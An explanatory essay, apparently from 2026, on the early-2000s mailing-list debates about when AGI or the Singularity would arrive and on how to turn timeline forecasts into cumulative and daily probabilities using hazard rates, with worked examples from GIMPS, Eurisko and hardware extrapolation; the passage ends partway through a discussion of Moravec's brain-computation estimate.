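# Is artificial general intelligence near? The early-2000s debate and how to reason about its probability over time

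## The question and the people who argued about it around 2000

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), also called human-level AI, is artificial intelligence that can do virtually any cognitive task about as well as a capable human. People can disagree about what meets this definition, including whether the systems of 2026 already do, but they were asking when AGI would arrive long before those systems existed. A person's set of beliefs about when it will arrive is called a timeline. These beliefs can be more or less reasonable even when the person doesn't know the date. For example, it is reasonable to believe that arrival tomorrow is very unlikely, or that arrival within fifty years is more likely than arrival within ten.

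Between roughly 1998 and 2008, a small group of futurists, philosophers and programmers argued about AI timelines in unusual detail, mostly by email. Few of them used the term AGI at first. According to *Timeline of AI timelines*, Mark Gubrud probably coined it in 1997 while writing about automated military production. The others wrote "AI", "strong AI" or, most often, "the Singularity", which usually meant the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence. They expected prediction to fail after that point.

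### The setting

AI research had a reputation for missing its predicted dates. Herbert Simon, one of its founders, had written in 1965 that machines would do any human work within twenty years. Moravec, in *Rise of the Robots*, conceded that robotics had "failed rather completely" to live up to predictions. Computers, however, were improving very fast. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, argued that because the machines of the 1970s had about the computing power of an insect, the failures of that period did not show that AI would fail on machines as powerful as a brain. This is a fair answer to the claim that AI will never succeed, but a weaker answer to doubts about a particular date, because the early researchers had also misjudged how hard the problem was.

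Much of the argument took place on the Extropians list, an email forum for people who expected science to extend human life and ability without limit. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's singularity concept. Thirteen did, and two weeks of open discussion on the list followed (Hanson 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). Yudkowsky (1999), in *LIST: Singularitarians*, praised the list's "concentrated future shock" but passed on a complaint that members seldom discussed what to do now. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the first message on a second list, SL4, to February 2000. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", the most startling grade of future technology, and one early member recalls in *My Recollection of How This All Got Started* that AGI was the big subject there.

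Eight people recur in the debate. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer in San Diego, popularized the word "Singularity". Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated how much computing a brain does and when machines would match it. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and author, extended such extrapolation to technology as a whole. Nick Bostrom was a philosopher at the London School of Economics in 1998 and later at Oxford. Hanson, then at Berkeley, kept asking the others exactly what they were claiming and why. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught programmer and theorist barely out of his teens, started SL4 and co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in July 2000. Eugene Leitl, who wrote from an academic address in Munich, posted regularly to the Extropians list. Dan Clemmensen, who designed data-communications equipment, predicted the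 earliest date of the eight.

### Which event?

These people often gave dates for different things. Bostrom was writing about superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He excluded companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects and, although they can do things no individual can, they do many other things worse than one person does. In *FAQ: superintelligence*, posted to the Extropians list, Bostrom (1998) also distinguished a weak form, a human-like mind running at higher speed, from a strong form that is qualitatively better.

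Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. He named calendar years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, and a deadline of "within thirty years" can keep moving. Vinge's range covers more than AGI, since he listed four routes to such intelligence: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up", very close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the brain. The chance that at least one of these succeeds by 2030 is at least as high as the chance that intelligent computers do.

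Other writers used "Singularity" to mean progress that becomes infinitely fast. Worley defined it this way in *Singularitarian FAQ*, written for people who wanted to help bring the event about. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: What is the singularity?*, gave the reasoning in its simplest form. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years, and AIs running on those computers then take over the research. The next doubling takes two years, the one after that one year, then six months, then three. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds four, so in theory infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Yudkowsky called such speculation half-serious and wanted to keep "Singularity" for Vinge's meaning. Sandberg (2001), in *Re: Singurapture*, doubted that there was a single event that could be dated. He expected escalating exponential change that would feel like "business as usual" each day to the people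 living through it.

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) used the term "seed AI" for a program that starts out less able than a human but can redesign itself, then use the ability it has gained to redesign itself again, until it exceeds human ability. Self-improvement can start after human programmers build AGI by themselves, but if a seed AI works, it starts before AGI exists, and the program may pass through human-level ability quickly.

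"AGI by 2030" might refer to the first laboratory system with human ability, whatever it costs to run, to a system cheap enough to replace human workers, or to the start of self-improvement. These events can be decades apart. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled thinking in the mid-1970s that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could assemble a brain's worth of computing power in about ten years, for a few billion dollars. By the mid-1980s he was estimating when a $10,000 computer would have that power, and he arrived at about 2020 or 2030. His estimate of the brain's computing power had risen tenfold in the meantime, which accounts for a little of the gap. Both predictions were for hardware only. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, expected the necessary hardware in cheap machines in the 2020s, yet in *Rise of the Robots*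 he expected machines to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050.

*RE: Dating TEOTWAWKI* ("the end of the world as we know it") (LaTorra, 2003) quotes a message to SL4 in which Dani Eder dated the Singularity by price alone. Eder estimated that a computer doing the work of one design engineer around the clock would be worth about $3 million, and that a brain is equivalent to between 100 and 100,000 teraflops, a teraflop being a trillion arithmetic operations per second. The break-even price is therefore between $30,000 and $30 per teraflop. Eder added seven years for people to put the machines to use. A laboratory could have an AGI long before that date and find it too expensive to use.

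According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), Kurzweil expects an AI that can do everything a human can by 2029 and the Singularity by 2045. How long a gap to expect depends on the speed of what the lists called takeoff. Vinge (2013), in *Technological Singularity*, a reprint of the 1993 essay with notes from 2003, describes a hard takeoff as a transition to superhuman control within a few hundred hours and a soft takeoff as one that lasts decades or even more than a century. Anyone who expects a soft takeoff therefore needs separate dates for AGI and the Singularity, while using a single date does little harm if one expects a hard takeoff.

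### Putting numbers on a date

Suppose that a forecaster in 2000 gives a chosen event a 10 percent chance of happening by the end of 2010, 30 percent by the end of 2020, 50 percent by the end of 2035 and 70 percent by the end of 2060. These probabilities are cumulative, meaning that each covers the whole period up to its date, so they can rise or stay level over time but never fall. The remaining 30 percent covers the chance that the event happens after 2060 or never happens. The median date, by which the event is as likely as not to have happened, is the end of 2035.

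Now suppose that 2020 ends without AGI. The forecaster must give up the 30 percent that lay on the years now past and scale up the other 70 percent until it makes a whole. The chance of arrival by the end of 2035 becomes (50 − 30) / (100 − 30), or about 29 percent. This is a conditional probability: the probability of one thing given another, here arrival by 2035 given no arrival by 2020. At the outset the same fifteen years had only 20 percent. The median, meanwhile, has moved back to about 2054, if the forecaster spreads the probability evenly between 2035 and 2060. (For a very short period, such as the next day, the conditional probability of arrival gives the hazard rate.)

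Forecasters on the lists also made assumptions about the world, usually that there would be no nuclear war or similar disaster. This assumption raises the probability they gave. If there is a 10 percent chance of a disaster that would rule out AGI, then a 50 percent forecast "assuming no disaster" is a 45 percent forecast overall.

### Forecasts, targets and possibilities

Many of the dates from this period were goals rather than forecasts. *The Plan to Singularity* set 2010 as the deadline for finishing a seed AI, with 2005 preferable, and Yudkowsky wrote in the same passage that this was "not the most likely date". He feared that nanotechnology, machinery built at the scale of molecules, would lead to weapons capable of destroying humanity, and he wanted AI to come first. A planner can reasonably set a target that will probably slip, and missing it doesn't mean the planner made a false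 prediction.

Bostrom's 1998 paper can also be misread as a prediction. Its abstract says the paper presents "the case for believing" that superhuman AI will arrive in the first third of the twenty-first century. In a postscript ten years later, Bostrom wrote that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately, that one could also make a case against, and that he put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50 percent. According to AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI*, a paper he wrote in 2000 similarly argued that the prospect of human-level AI before 2050 deserved to be taken seriously, which a person can accept while still expecting it to arrive later.

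Two members of the Extropians list argued over whether anyone should predict when the Singularity would happen. In October 2000 Andrew Lias wrote that it might happen by 2020, or in 2520, or tomorrow, and that it was foolish to assert more. Leitl (2000), in *Re: Eliezer S. Yudkowsky' whopper*, found this too harsh and replied, "We can surely assign probabilities." Assuming civilisation escaped disaster, he put the probability extremely low for the next day, rising quickly to a peak slightly after 2020, and said he would be "genuinely surprised" if nothing had happened by 2050. Lias (2000), answering the next day, agreed with nearly all of this, and he too would be surprised by a date after 2050. But he objected to saying so in public, because a group that named a year and saw it pass would no longer be taken seriously on anything else, as happens to religious sects that set a date for the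 end of the world.

Lias had a point about reputation, but his cautious claim that something may well happen within our lifetimes is hard to test because it fits almost any course of events. Leitl's version is easier to test. If nothing has happened by 2030, that would count against it somewhat, and if nothing has happened by 2050, that would count against it a great deal.

### From 2006 to after 2050

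In October 2001, in *Re: Posthuman Politics*, Spike Jones asked the Extropians list for names for the schools of thought about when the Singularity would come. He expected it in about fifty years, around 2051. Clemmensen (2001) replied that he expected it in 2006, that Yudkowsky expected it in about 2008, and that most "mainstream" projections fell between 2020 and 2050, with newer ones closer to 2015 or 2020.

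Clemmensen predicted in 1996 that the Singularity would come within ten years. Clemmensen (2001), in *Re-introducing Dan Clemmensen*, repeated the prediction but said people should disregard any forecast made more than a year ahead. Clemmensen (2002), in *Re: We're stuck with each other*, called the year arbitrary and "a guess", though not a ridiculous one. Because his projection might be wrong, he was still saving for a retirement in about 2015 and for his daughter's college education, which would start in 2008. He evidently gave the years after 2006 much more probability than his single date suggests.

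Within two hours, Yudkowsky (2001) objected in the same thread to being assigned a single date. He replied that his estimate was a curve that peaked at 2008 to 2010, with less than 5 percent at 2005 and at 2020, provided that there was no nuclear war and that the Singularity Institute existed. If the 5 percent figures refer to the tails of the curve, at least 90 percent of the probability lies between those years. This matches his post the next day, which said that 2005 to 2020 covered "nine-tenths of the probability spectrum" (Yudkowsky, 2001). Without an organised effort, he would extend the range to 2025. He called a Singularity in 2050 absurd. Earlier that year, a correspondent recalled him naming 2035 and then 2025, and in *Re: What's in store for 2008?*, Yudkowsky (2001) explained the move to 2008 chiefly by saying that he had worked out how to build a seed AI himself.

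According to Worley's FAQ, all Singularitarians expected the event by about 2030, but they had joined a movement to bring it about. People on the wider list disagreed a lot. Leitl thought the event most likely just after 2020, in a period to which Yudkowsky gave less than one chance in twenty. Jones's date was later than any Yudkowsky thought worth planning for. Yet all three read the same list and knew the same trends in computing. One member wondered whether young people simply expect faster change, and Clemmensen replied that he was in his fifties.

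They also disagreed about what sort of argument could settle the matter. In July 2001, a member asked for numbers and facts on either side. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: life extension advocacy plans*, questioned their usefulness and argued that if the figures were loose enough to support any conclusion, projection was the wrong method. He relied instead on his feel for the technologies, and felt that "almost all of the race has already been run".

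## The probability that it happens on a given day

In October 2000, Andrew Lias wrote that the Singularity might come tomorrow, by 2020 or in 2520, because nobody knew what would bring the date forward or push it back. He could imagine an obscure line of research that "hits the jackpot" overnight, but also a long delay, because people had both overestimated and underestimated technological progress before. Golden-age science-fiction writers expected moon colonies by 2000, but none of them imagined a computer that wasn't gigantic.

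Leitl could accept all of this and still assign probabilities, because "might" is consistent with any probability above zero. Lias wrote back the next day and admitted that he had chosen tomorrow and 2520 as deliberate extremes and had "private guesstimates".

Three months later, Leitl was the sceptic. A newcomer to the Extropians list asked whether members were eating less or had signed up for cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later) to improve their chances of living to see the Singularity. Spike Jones answered that he had mildly restricted his calories for 23 years and put his chances at about 60 percent. Leitl didn't see how anyone could give a meaningful number without assuming that the Singularity had a fixed date and would not kill Jones. Yudkowsky replied, "You don't need a fixed date to generate a probability". He pointed out that an insurance company sets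 a premium without knowing when the customer will die.

If 1 in 1,000 customers of a certain age dies within the year, and the insurer pays $100,000 for each death, it breaks even at a premium of $100. Calculating Jones's chance of living to see the Singularity takes one more step, because both its date and the date of his death are uncertain. One multiplies the probability that the Singularity arrives in each period by the chance that Jones is alive then, and adds up the results. This doesn't require picking a year for the Singularity. For example, the imaginary forecaster of 2000 gives 10 percent to the years up to 2010 and 20 percent each to 2011–2020, 2021–2035 and 2036–2060. Suppose that Jones's chances of being alive in the four periods are 98, 90, 75 and 30 percent. His chance of living to see the Singularity is then 9.8 + 18 + 15 + 6, or about 49 percent.

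Yudkowsky was therefore right about the logic. But insurers estimate probabilities from records of millions of deaths, and no Singularity had ever been recorded. Jones sided with Yudkowsky but conceded that he had not worked out his 60 percent estimate scientifically, because he didn't understand enough about AI. Leitl was also right that someone could live to see the Singularity without surviving it. Another member, John Clark, thought it more important to be alive one day after the Singularity, and said only that the probability was greater than zero and less than one.

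### The hazard rate

A mortality table lists, for each age, the chance that a person who has reached that age will die within the next year. The hazard rate applies the same idea to any event, over a period as short as one likes. It is how likely the event is to happen now if it hasn't happened yet.

To define it exactly, let S(t) be the probability that the event has not happened by time t. Statisticians call this the survival function. Let f(t) be the density: the probability per unit of time, judged from the start, that the event happens at t. The hazard rate is

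h(t) = f(t) / S(t).

The density is also the speed at which survival falls, so f(t) = −dS/dt, and h(t) is therefore −(dS/dt)/S(t). By the rules of calculus this equals minus the rate of change of the natural logarithm of S. Survival starts at 1, whose logarithm is 0, so adding up the hazard from the start to time t gives

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(u) du),

where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x.

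Counting in days leads to the same formula. The chance of getting through a run of days without the event is the product of the chances of getting through each day, (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃) and so on. When each daily chance p is small, 1 − p is very nearly e^(−p), so the product is very nearly e^(−(p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + …)).

Suppose the chance is 1 in 10,000 every day. A decade has about 3,652 days, so the daily chances add up to 0.365. The chance that the event doesn't happen in that decade is exp(−0.365), or 0.69, which leaves about a 31 percent chance that it does. The plain sum, 36.5 percent, is too high because it counts some possible histories more than once. Over thirty years the sum would be 110 percent, while the correct figure is 67 percent.

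The chance of arrival within a decade can also be converted into a constant daily chance. A 10 percent chance within a decade corresponds to a daily chance of 1 in 35,000, a 50 percent chance to 1 in 5,300, and a 90 percent chance to 1 in 1,600. People who strongly disagree about the decade can therefore agree that arrival tomorrow is very unlikely.

Any constant hazard, however small, makes the event certain eventually. A forecaster who gives a 30 percent chance to "never" must therefore assume that the hazard falls toward zero, fast enough that its total over all future time is about 1.2, because exp(−1.2) is about 0.3. Lias also considered the possibility of "never". He recalled Vinge's warning that if the brain turned out to be five or six orders of magnitude more complex than people estimated, copying its intelligence might be possible in principle but impossible in practice, though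 both men doubted this.

### Record primes

Yudkowsky's reply delighted Jones, who had been working for months on the same kind of problem in a field where he could do the sums. A volunteer project, the Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search (GIMPS), uses ordinary people's computers to look for Mersenne primes, which are prime numbers of the form 2ⁿ − 1, such as 7 or 31. Nobody knows when it will next break the record for the largest known prime. Jones nevertheless calculated the probability of a record on any given day from four factors:

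- The number of participants was increasing linearly.
- The power of their computers was increasing exponentially.
- The chance that a given candidate is prime was falling logarithmically as the candidates grew.
- The computing needed to test each candidate was increasing exponentially.

Jones combined them and got a daily chance of about 1 in 160 on 1 June 1999, just after the last record, and 1 in 640 for the day after he wrote, 3 January 2001. He described the trend in two ways: the probability was decreasing linearly, and its inverse was increasing linearly. These are different claims. The inverse had risen from 160 to 640 in 582 days, or by about 0.825 a day. If it went on rising at that pace, it would reach about 941 by the end of 2001. The hazard added up over the year is then

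(1 / 0.825) × ln(941 / 640) ≈ 0.467,

and exp(−0.467) is 0.63. This is the 63 percent chance that Jones gave of going "hungry in 2001 as well". Had he kept the daily chance at 1 in 640 all year, he would have got 57 percent. Had he let the probability itself fall in a straight line, it would have hit zero in the middle of July, with an 86 percent chance of no record in 2001 and no chance of one afterwards.

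GIMPS (2001) announced that Michael Cameron, a 20-year-old volunteer in Ontario, had found a record prime of 4,053,946 digits on 14 November, after his home computer had worked on it part-time for 45 days. Jones's model gave a record that year a 37 percent chance, so the discovery hardly counts against him. The longer period from the start of 2001 to the end of 2008 is stronger evidence. The straight line for the inverse predicts about 1.9 records in that period, but GIMPS lists seven. If the line had been right, the chance of seven or more would have been about 1 in 300.

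Jones had forecast only one year ahead and never claimed that the line would hold for eight. Such a model can go wrong because two of its factors are exponential and have opposing effects. The result depends on the small difference between them, so a slight error in either growth rate compounds over time.

Primes were an easy case, because a forecaster knows what counts as an attempt and how much computing it takes. Number theory gives an estimate of how many candidates will succeed, nobody disputes a success once a second computer has confirmed it, and by January 2001 GIMPS had four successes against which Jones could check his figures. For AI, nobody can list the candidate designs, say how much computing each needs, or estimate what fraction would work, and there were no past successes. One can quantify the growth of computers or of the research workforce, but not how much a given increase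 adds to the chance of success. Jones's method shows that a daily probability can make sense without a date, but it doesn't help choose the number for AI, which has to come from a judgement about longer periods.

### Constant, rising and multi-step hazards

Forecasters who agree on the probability of AGI arriving within a decade may disagree about how that probability is distributed over the decade, and about what to expect afterward if AGI hasn't arrived. The table compares three patterns, with numbers chosen so that each gives about a 31 percent chance in the first ten years.

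| Pattern | Chance in the first year | Chance in the first decade | Chance in the second decade, if the first is empty | Daily chance after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant: 1 in 10,000 every day | 3.6% | 31% | 31% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Rising steadily from zero | 0.4% | 31% | 67% | 1 in 5,000 |
| Three breakthroughs in sequence, each with a 1 in 1,890 chance per day once work on it can start | 0.1% | 31% | 63% | 1 in 4,900 |

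A constant hazard suits an event that depends on luck alone. Someone who expects an isolated genius to stumble on the answer might think of AI this way, and would give the same odds for the next decade in 2001 as in 2011. Few people on the lists thought this way, since most expected faster computers, more researchers and more money, all of which suggest that the chance rises over time.

How fast the daily chance rises strongly affects how spread out the likely dates are. Suppose the chance was one in a million when Leitl wrote in October 2000, and that it doubled every two years. The probability of arrival would then reach 10 percent in early 2014, 50 percent in the middle of 2019 and 90 percent at the end of 2022. The most likely day would fall in July 2020, not far from Leitl's peak. But Leitl said only that he would be surprised by a date after 2050, so his curve must have been much wider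 than this one, and his hazard must have climbed more slowly. Anyone who thinks the daily chance grows exponentially at about this rate is committed to a narrow range of dates, whether or not they feel confident about it.

In this example, the peak of the density curve is easy to misread because the hazard keeps doubling after the density starts to fall in July 2020. Seen from 2000, the event is less likely to happen on a given day in 2024 than on one in 2020, mainly because it will probably have happened already. If it hasn't happened by 2024, the hazard for the next day is about four times what it was in 2020.

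In the three-breakthrough pattern, the chance that the event happens tomorrow starts at about 1 in 40 billion, because all three breakthroughs would have to come within one day. Once researchers have made two of them, the daily chance rises to 1 in 1,890. A forecaster who thinks several breakthroughs are missing can therefore dismiss the chance that the event happens tomorrow and still take seriously the chance that it happens within the decade, while one who thinks only one is missing can't dismiss tomorrow so easily. Much of the disagreement about imminent arrival is about how many breakthroughs are still missing.

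### From a curve to a single day

On 16 October 2001, Yudkowsky gave a 90 percent probability to the years 2005 to 2020, which is definite enough to convert into daily chances. This calculation assumes that he meant the fifteen years from the start of 2005 to the start of 2020, that the 90 percent is spread evenly over those 5,478 days, and that the remaining 10 percent covers later dates or never. The chance on the first day is then 0.9 divided by 5,478, or about 1 in 6,100. If it hasn't happened by the middle of 2012, 45 percent of the original probability has been ruled out, and the daily chance is about 1 in 3,300. If it hasn't happened by the last day, little more than the final 10 percent remains, and the chance that day is about 1 in 610. The chance for a whole year, if it hasn't happened before that year, rises from 6 percent for 2005 to 37.5 percent for 2019.

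This tenfold increase comes from assuming that the event will almost certainly happen before a deadline, and it doesn't require anything in the world to speed up. Somebody who kept to the curve would have had to become steadily more confident that the event was imminent as the deadline approached, even though fifteen years without a Singularity increasingly suggested that the curve was wrong.

The curve that Yudkowsky had described the day before peaked at 2008 to 2010. To turn it into daily figures, suppose that exactly 5 percent of the probability lies before 2005, 5 percent lies after the start of 2020, and the rest forms a triangle that peaks at the start of 2009. The daily chance, assuming it has not happened yet, is then about 1 in 2,200 at the start of 2009 and rises to about 1 in 1,250 by the start of 2015, well past the peak. Spreading the first 5 percent evenly over the three years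 and two months before 2005 gives a chance of only about 1 in 23,000 for the day after he wrote.

He extended the window to 2025 for the case with no organised effort to bring about the Singularity. A 90% probability spread evenly over those twenty years gives a chance of 1 in 8,100 on the first day, compared with 1 in 6,100 for the shorter window. By this calculation, the organised effort raised the first-day chance by about a third.

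The same conversion works for current forecasts. In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) argued that experts disagree so much that most people should spread their probability over a wide range of dates. He reported a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who is known for predicting early dates, of when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo gave a 28 percent chance that this happens during the current American presidential term, 35 percent during the next, 13 percent during the one after that and 24 percent later. Ord himself forecast when AI will be doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and be able to take over the world if its aims are bad. He gave about a 1 in 5 chance that this happens within five years, with a median of 2038 and an 80 percent range of 3 to 100 years away. The table treats the chance as constant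 within each period and counts from the spring of 2026.

| Forecast | Period | Chance within it, if there has been no arrival before | Average daily chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | To January 2029 | 28% | 1 in 3,100 |
| Kokotajlo | 2029 to 2033 | 49% | 1 in 2,200 |
| Kokotajlo | 2033 to 2037 | 35% | 1 in 3,400 |
| Ord | First three years | 10% | 1 in 10,400 |
| Ord | Next two years | 11% | 1 in 6,200 |
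| Then to 2038 (Ord) | About seven years | 38% | 1 in 5,400 |
| After 2038 (Ord) | Until a century from now | 80% | 1 in 20,000 |

Both forecasts have a daily chance that rises for some years and then falls. *An inflection point for probability estimates of the AI takeoff?*, posted as a question on the forum LessWrong in 2011, asked whether the estimate for the next ten years would ever start to fall. The questioner assumed that it would first rise from one decade to the next as technology improved. Under any of the three patterns in the first table, the estimate never falls. In Ord's figures it falls at some point after the 2030s, from over 40 percent for the coming decade to an average of about 17 percent per decade. One reason for such a drop would be that a long delay suggests the problem is harder than the forecaster thought.

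### Switching on Eurisko

So far we have assumed that each day within a period has the same chance as the days around it, or nearly the same. This simplifies the arithmetic, but a program can't improve itself until somebody runs it, and people don't start a new kind of program every day.

Yudkowsky gave an extreme example in April 2001. *Making HAL Your Pal*, a Wired profile (McCullagh, 2001), reported his belief that when one researcher booted up a program, there was a 5 percent chance that the Singularity was about to happen. The program was Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat wrote in the early 1980s. Yudkowsky was 21 when the article appeared, so he was judging, about two decades later, what someone could reasonably have believed on the day. A reader could easily mistake this for a fear he had at the time, because the article names neither the researcher nor the program.

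Eurisko worked by searching for new rules of thumb, including rules for finding better rules. *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009), a post on LessWrong, recounted reports that Eurisko had become world champion at a wargame and designed good integrated circuits. The post also complained that Lenat had never released the code and that, as far as its author knew, nobody had confirmed the results. The important point for Yudkowsky was that people in the early 1980s had no experience of such a program. In 1997 he had already written that, "for all we knew at the time", the Singularity could have occurred when Lenat started Eurisko.

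A 5 percent chance in a single event is much larger than the daily figures above. At 1 in 10,000 a day, it takes 513 ordinary days to reach the same cumulative risk. Five percent is also the upper limit on Yudkowsky's October 2001 curve for the whole period before 2005.

Someone who gives one program a 5 percent chance of leading to a Singularity can't give the same chance to many others. After fourteen launches at 5 percent each, the chance that at least one has succeeded is above half, and after forty-five it is 90 percent. Researchers have started far more novel programs than that, and none of those before 2001 led to a Singularity. So either Eurisko was a very special case, or 5 percent was too high. Eurisko's failure to produce a Singularity doesn't settle which, because an event with a 5 percent chance fails to happen nineteen times out of twenty.

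In the comments on the 2009 post, someone asked whether the distance from "ooh, cool" to disaster could be so short. A commenter replied that any self-modifying program even slightly "cooler" than its predecessors had a noticeable chance of going wrong, because nobody knew how many such steps remained. Another answered that everyone could then feel safe, since AI did not appear to be making even incremental progress, and cited a 2005 paper by leading researchers in which an elaborate learning algorithm controlled a simulated monkey in a playroom five squares by five. A third objected that effectiveness can jump, since the brains of great apes and humans are very similar, yet humans obviously achieve far more.

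The argument about apes shows that a small change in design can have large effects, but not that the next one will. Estimating the probability for a particular launch requires a rough idea of how many improvements are still to come, which the commenter who thought each step risky admitted not knowing. A forecaster who thinks there are probably hundreds should give an average step a fraction of one percent, and would need a special reason to go higher.

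How much the probability varies from day to day also depends on what a person knows. Lenat knew when he was about to start Eurisko, while someone outside his laboratory could only spread the probability over the months when a launch might happen. Both could reasonably give very different probabilities for the same day. For an outsider, a smooth hazard is a fair summary of many launches at unknown times, but an insider who relied on it would underestimate the risk on the day of a launch and overestimate it on all other days.

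Some events change the daily probability for a long time afterwards. In the same 1997 message, Yudkowsky expected several years to pass before "Big Money" started pouring into Singularity development. Once it did, he gave odds of 2 to 1 that either the Singularity or the death of the world would follow within two years, which is about 1 in 665 a day. A single median date would hide the difference between the quiet period, whose length is unknown, and the very dangerous one that follows.

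### "Any day now"

In that message, Yudkowsky was replying to Clemmensen, who had said he hadn't realised that Yudkowsky was in the "any day now" camp. Yudkowsky said he was, but "more in the sense of potential than probability". He thought the most probable year was 2008, which he had reached by what he called his "oddest calculating method yet".

He based this potential on what already existed. He thought the World Wide Web was more than powerful enough to "wake up" if people knew how to program it, and that nanotechnology might be one breakthrough away. He also thought he could almost certainly program the seed of a superhuman mind on the computer in front of him, if he knew how. In all three claims, only knowledge is missing, and since people sometimes have ideas suddenly, the hazard can't be zero.

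Moravec would have disagreed that a home computer was powerful enough. He expected cheap machines to match the brain's computing power only in the 2020s. If AI needs that much power, no idea, however good, could have produced it on a home computer in 1997, and the daily chance stays close to zero until the hardware improves. Whether AI needs better hardware is a factual disagreement, and it is the part of the "any day now" view that one can argue about, because merely saying that AI could arrive tomorrow is compatible with a chance of 1 in 100 or 1 in a billion.

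People easily go from thinking something is possible to feeling that it is imminent. Yudkowsky told Wired, "I wouldn't be surprised if tomorrow was the Final Dawn". Six months later, his own curve implied a chance of about 1 in 23,000 that it would come the next day. Someone who believes that should be extremely surprised if it does. The most charitable reading is that he meant nothing he knew ruled it out, so it would not have overturned his picture of the world. But in everyday speech, "I wouldn't be surprised" suggests a much higher chance.

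According to McCullagh, Yudkowsky said he had no time for a traditional adolescence because the danger could come "as early as tomorrow". The chance of arrival tomorrow barely affects a decision about schooling, which depends on the chance of arrival before the schooling brings its benefits, and that may take ten or twenty years. At a constant 1 in 10,000 a day, the probability of arrival during four years of high school is 14 percent. If it has not arrived by then, the probability over the following decade is 31 percent. Ord made this kind of calculation about writing a book. He gave transformative AI a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within the five years or so that a book takes to have much effect, so the risk of being too late removes only a fifth of the book's expected value.

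In October 2001, Yudkowsky also reasoned about years instead of days. He asked other members to imagine, as an exercise, that everything they did had to be finished by 2008 to do any good. When Jones took this to mean that Yudkowsky made no plans beyond eight or ten years, Yudkowsky objected that he could plan for an eight-year cutoff without being limited to one. But he thought that planning for anything after 2030 was "pretty silly", except in case of a nuclear war or similar catastrophe.

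### Arrival without a day

Sandberg had doubted that AGI would arrive as a single event that could be dated. If machines improve so gradually that each month feels much like the last, asking for the probability that AGI arrives on a given day may seem meaningless.

Ord accepts that the boundary is vague but defends the concept with a story about hikers. From the valley, they see a mountain that rises through the clouds, and they discuss what it will be like inside the cloud and above it. Hours later they notice a faint haze, which gradually thickens until they can see only eight metres, and later thins out. They can't say when they entered the cloud, but they certainly did, and they were right to bring rope for the poor visibility. The idea of being in the cloud was most useful when they were planning the route and least useful at the cloud's edges.

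To calculate the probability, one can replace the vague event with a test and use the first day a system passes it as the date. One survey, for example, asked forecasters when AI would be able to replace 99 percent of current fully remote jobs. But when a commenter urged Ord to use measurable milestones, he replied that people get stuck on the last detail of a precise definition. Perhaps 1 percent of remote jobs will always go to humans because the law requires a responsible person. The test might then stay unmet long after AI has transformed the economy, and its date would have little to do with the reasons people asked.

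The vagueness matters more when the period it covers is long compared with the range of the forecast. Suppose reasonable people could place the arrival of AGI anywhere within a three-year period. This would hardly change the average daily chance for Ord, whose 80 percent range spans 97 years. It would matter much more for Clemmensen, who in 2001 gave 2006 as the date. If the vague period were as long as the whole range of plausible dates, a daily probability would reflect only the choice of definition.

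A gradual arrival changes what a daily chance means. If ability climbs slowly and people can measure it, they can see when the threshold is far away. The chance of crossing it tomorrow is then practically zero, and it becomes large only near the threshold. In that case, a figure of 1 in 10,000 reflects a forecaster's uncertainty about how fast ability will climb, rather than a small risk each day of a sudden transformation. The objection therefore weakens the "any day now" view, which needs a sudden jump, much more than it weakens the hazard rate.

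The choice of threshold has become a practical matter in 2026. Ord cites a February piece in *Nature* which argued that the best AI systems already count as AGI. He would set the bar higher, but he agrees that it is debatable whether AGI has arrived. On the definition in *Nature*, it makes no sense to ask for the chance that AGI arrives tomorrow, because it already has. If the threshold is instead AI that doubles the rate of technological progress, Ord's forecast implies a chance of about 1 in 10,000 that it arrives tomorrow.

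## Extrapolating computing power and economic growth to a date

A daily probability for AGI has to come from a judgement about years or decades. In the years around 2000, people most often based that judgement on computer speed. AI Impacts lists 21 substantial analyses of when human-level AI will arrive, written between 1970 and 2015, and about a dozen rely at least partly on hardware.

The usual argument has four steps. The forecaster estimates how many operations per second a human brain performs, looks up how many a computer performs now, extends the trend in computer speed until the two match, and allows some time for the software. If the brain performs R operations per second, today's computer performs C, and speed doubles every d years, the hardware will be ready in

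d × log₂(R / C) years,

where log₂(R / C) is the number of doublings it takes to get from C to R. Most people called the trend Moore's law, after Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel. Moore had only counted the components on a chip, and Bostrom suggested using the name for growth in computing power per dollar.

Anyone could look up C, and most people put d between one and two years. Estimating R was much harder.

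### Moravec's retina and Bostrom's synapses

Moravec started from the retina because it is one of the few pieces of nervous tissue whose job computers could already do. It sends the brain about a million signals for edges and motion, updated about ten times per second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so matching the retina takes 1,000,000 × 100 × 10, or a billion, instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain.

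The last step, scaling from the retina to the whole brain, matters most. Moravec scaled by volume, but he also wrote that the retina has about 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion. Scaling by neuron count multiplies the retina's figure by only 1,000 and gives 10¹², which the best supercomputers of 1998 had already passed. He didn't explain why volume is the better guide.

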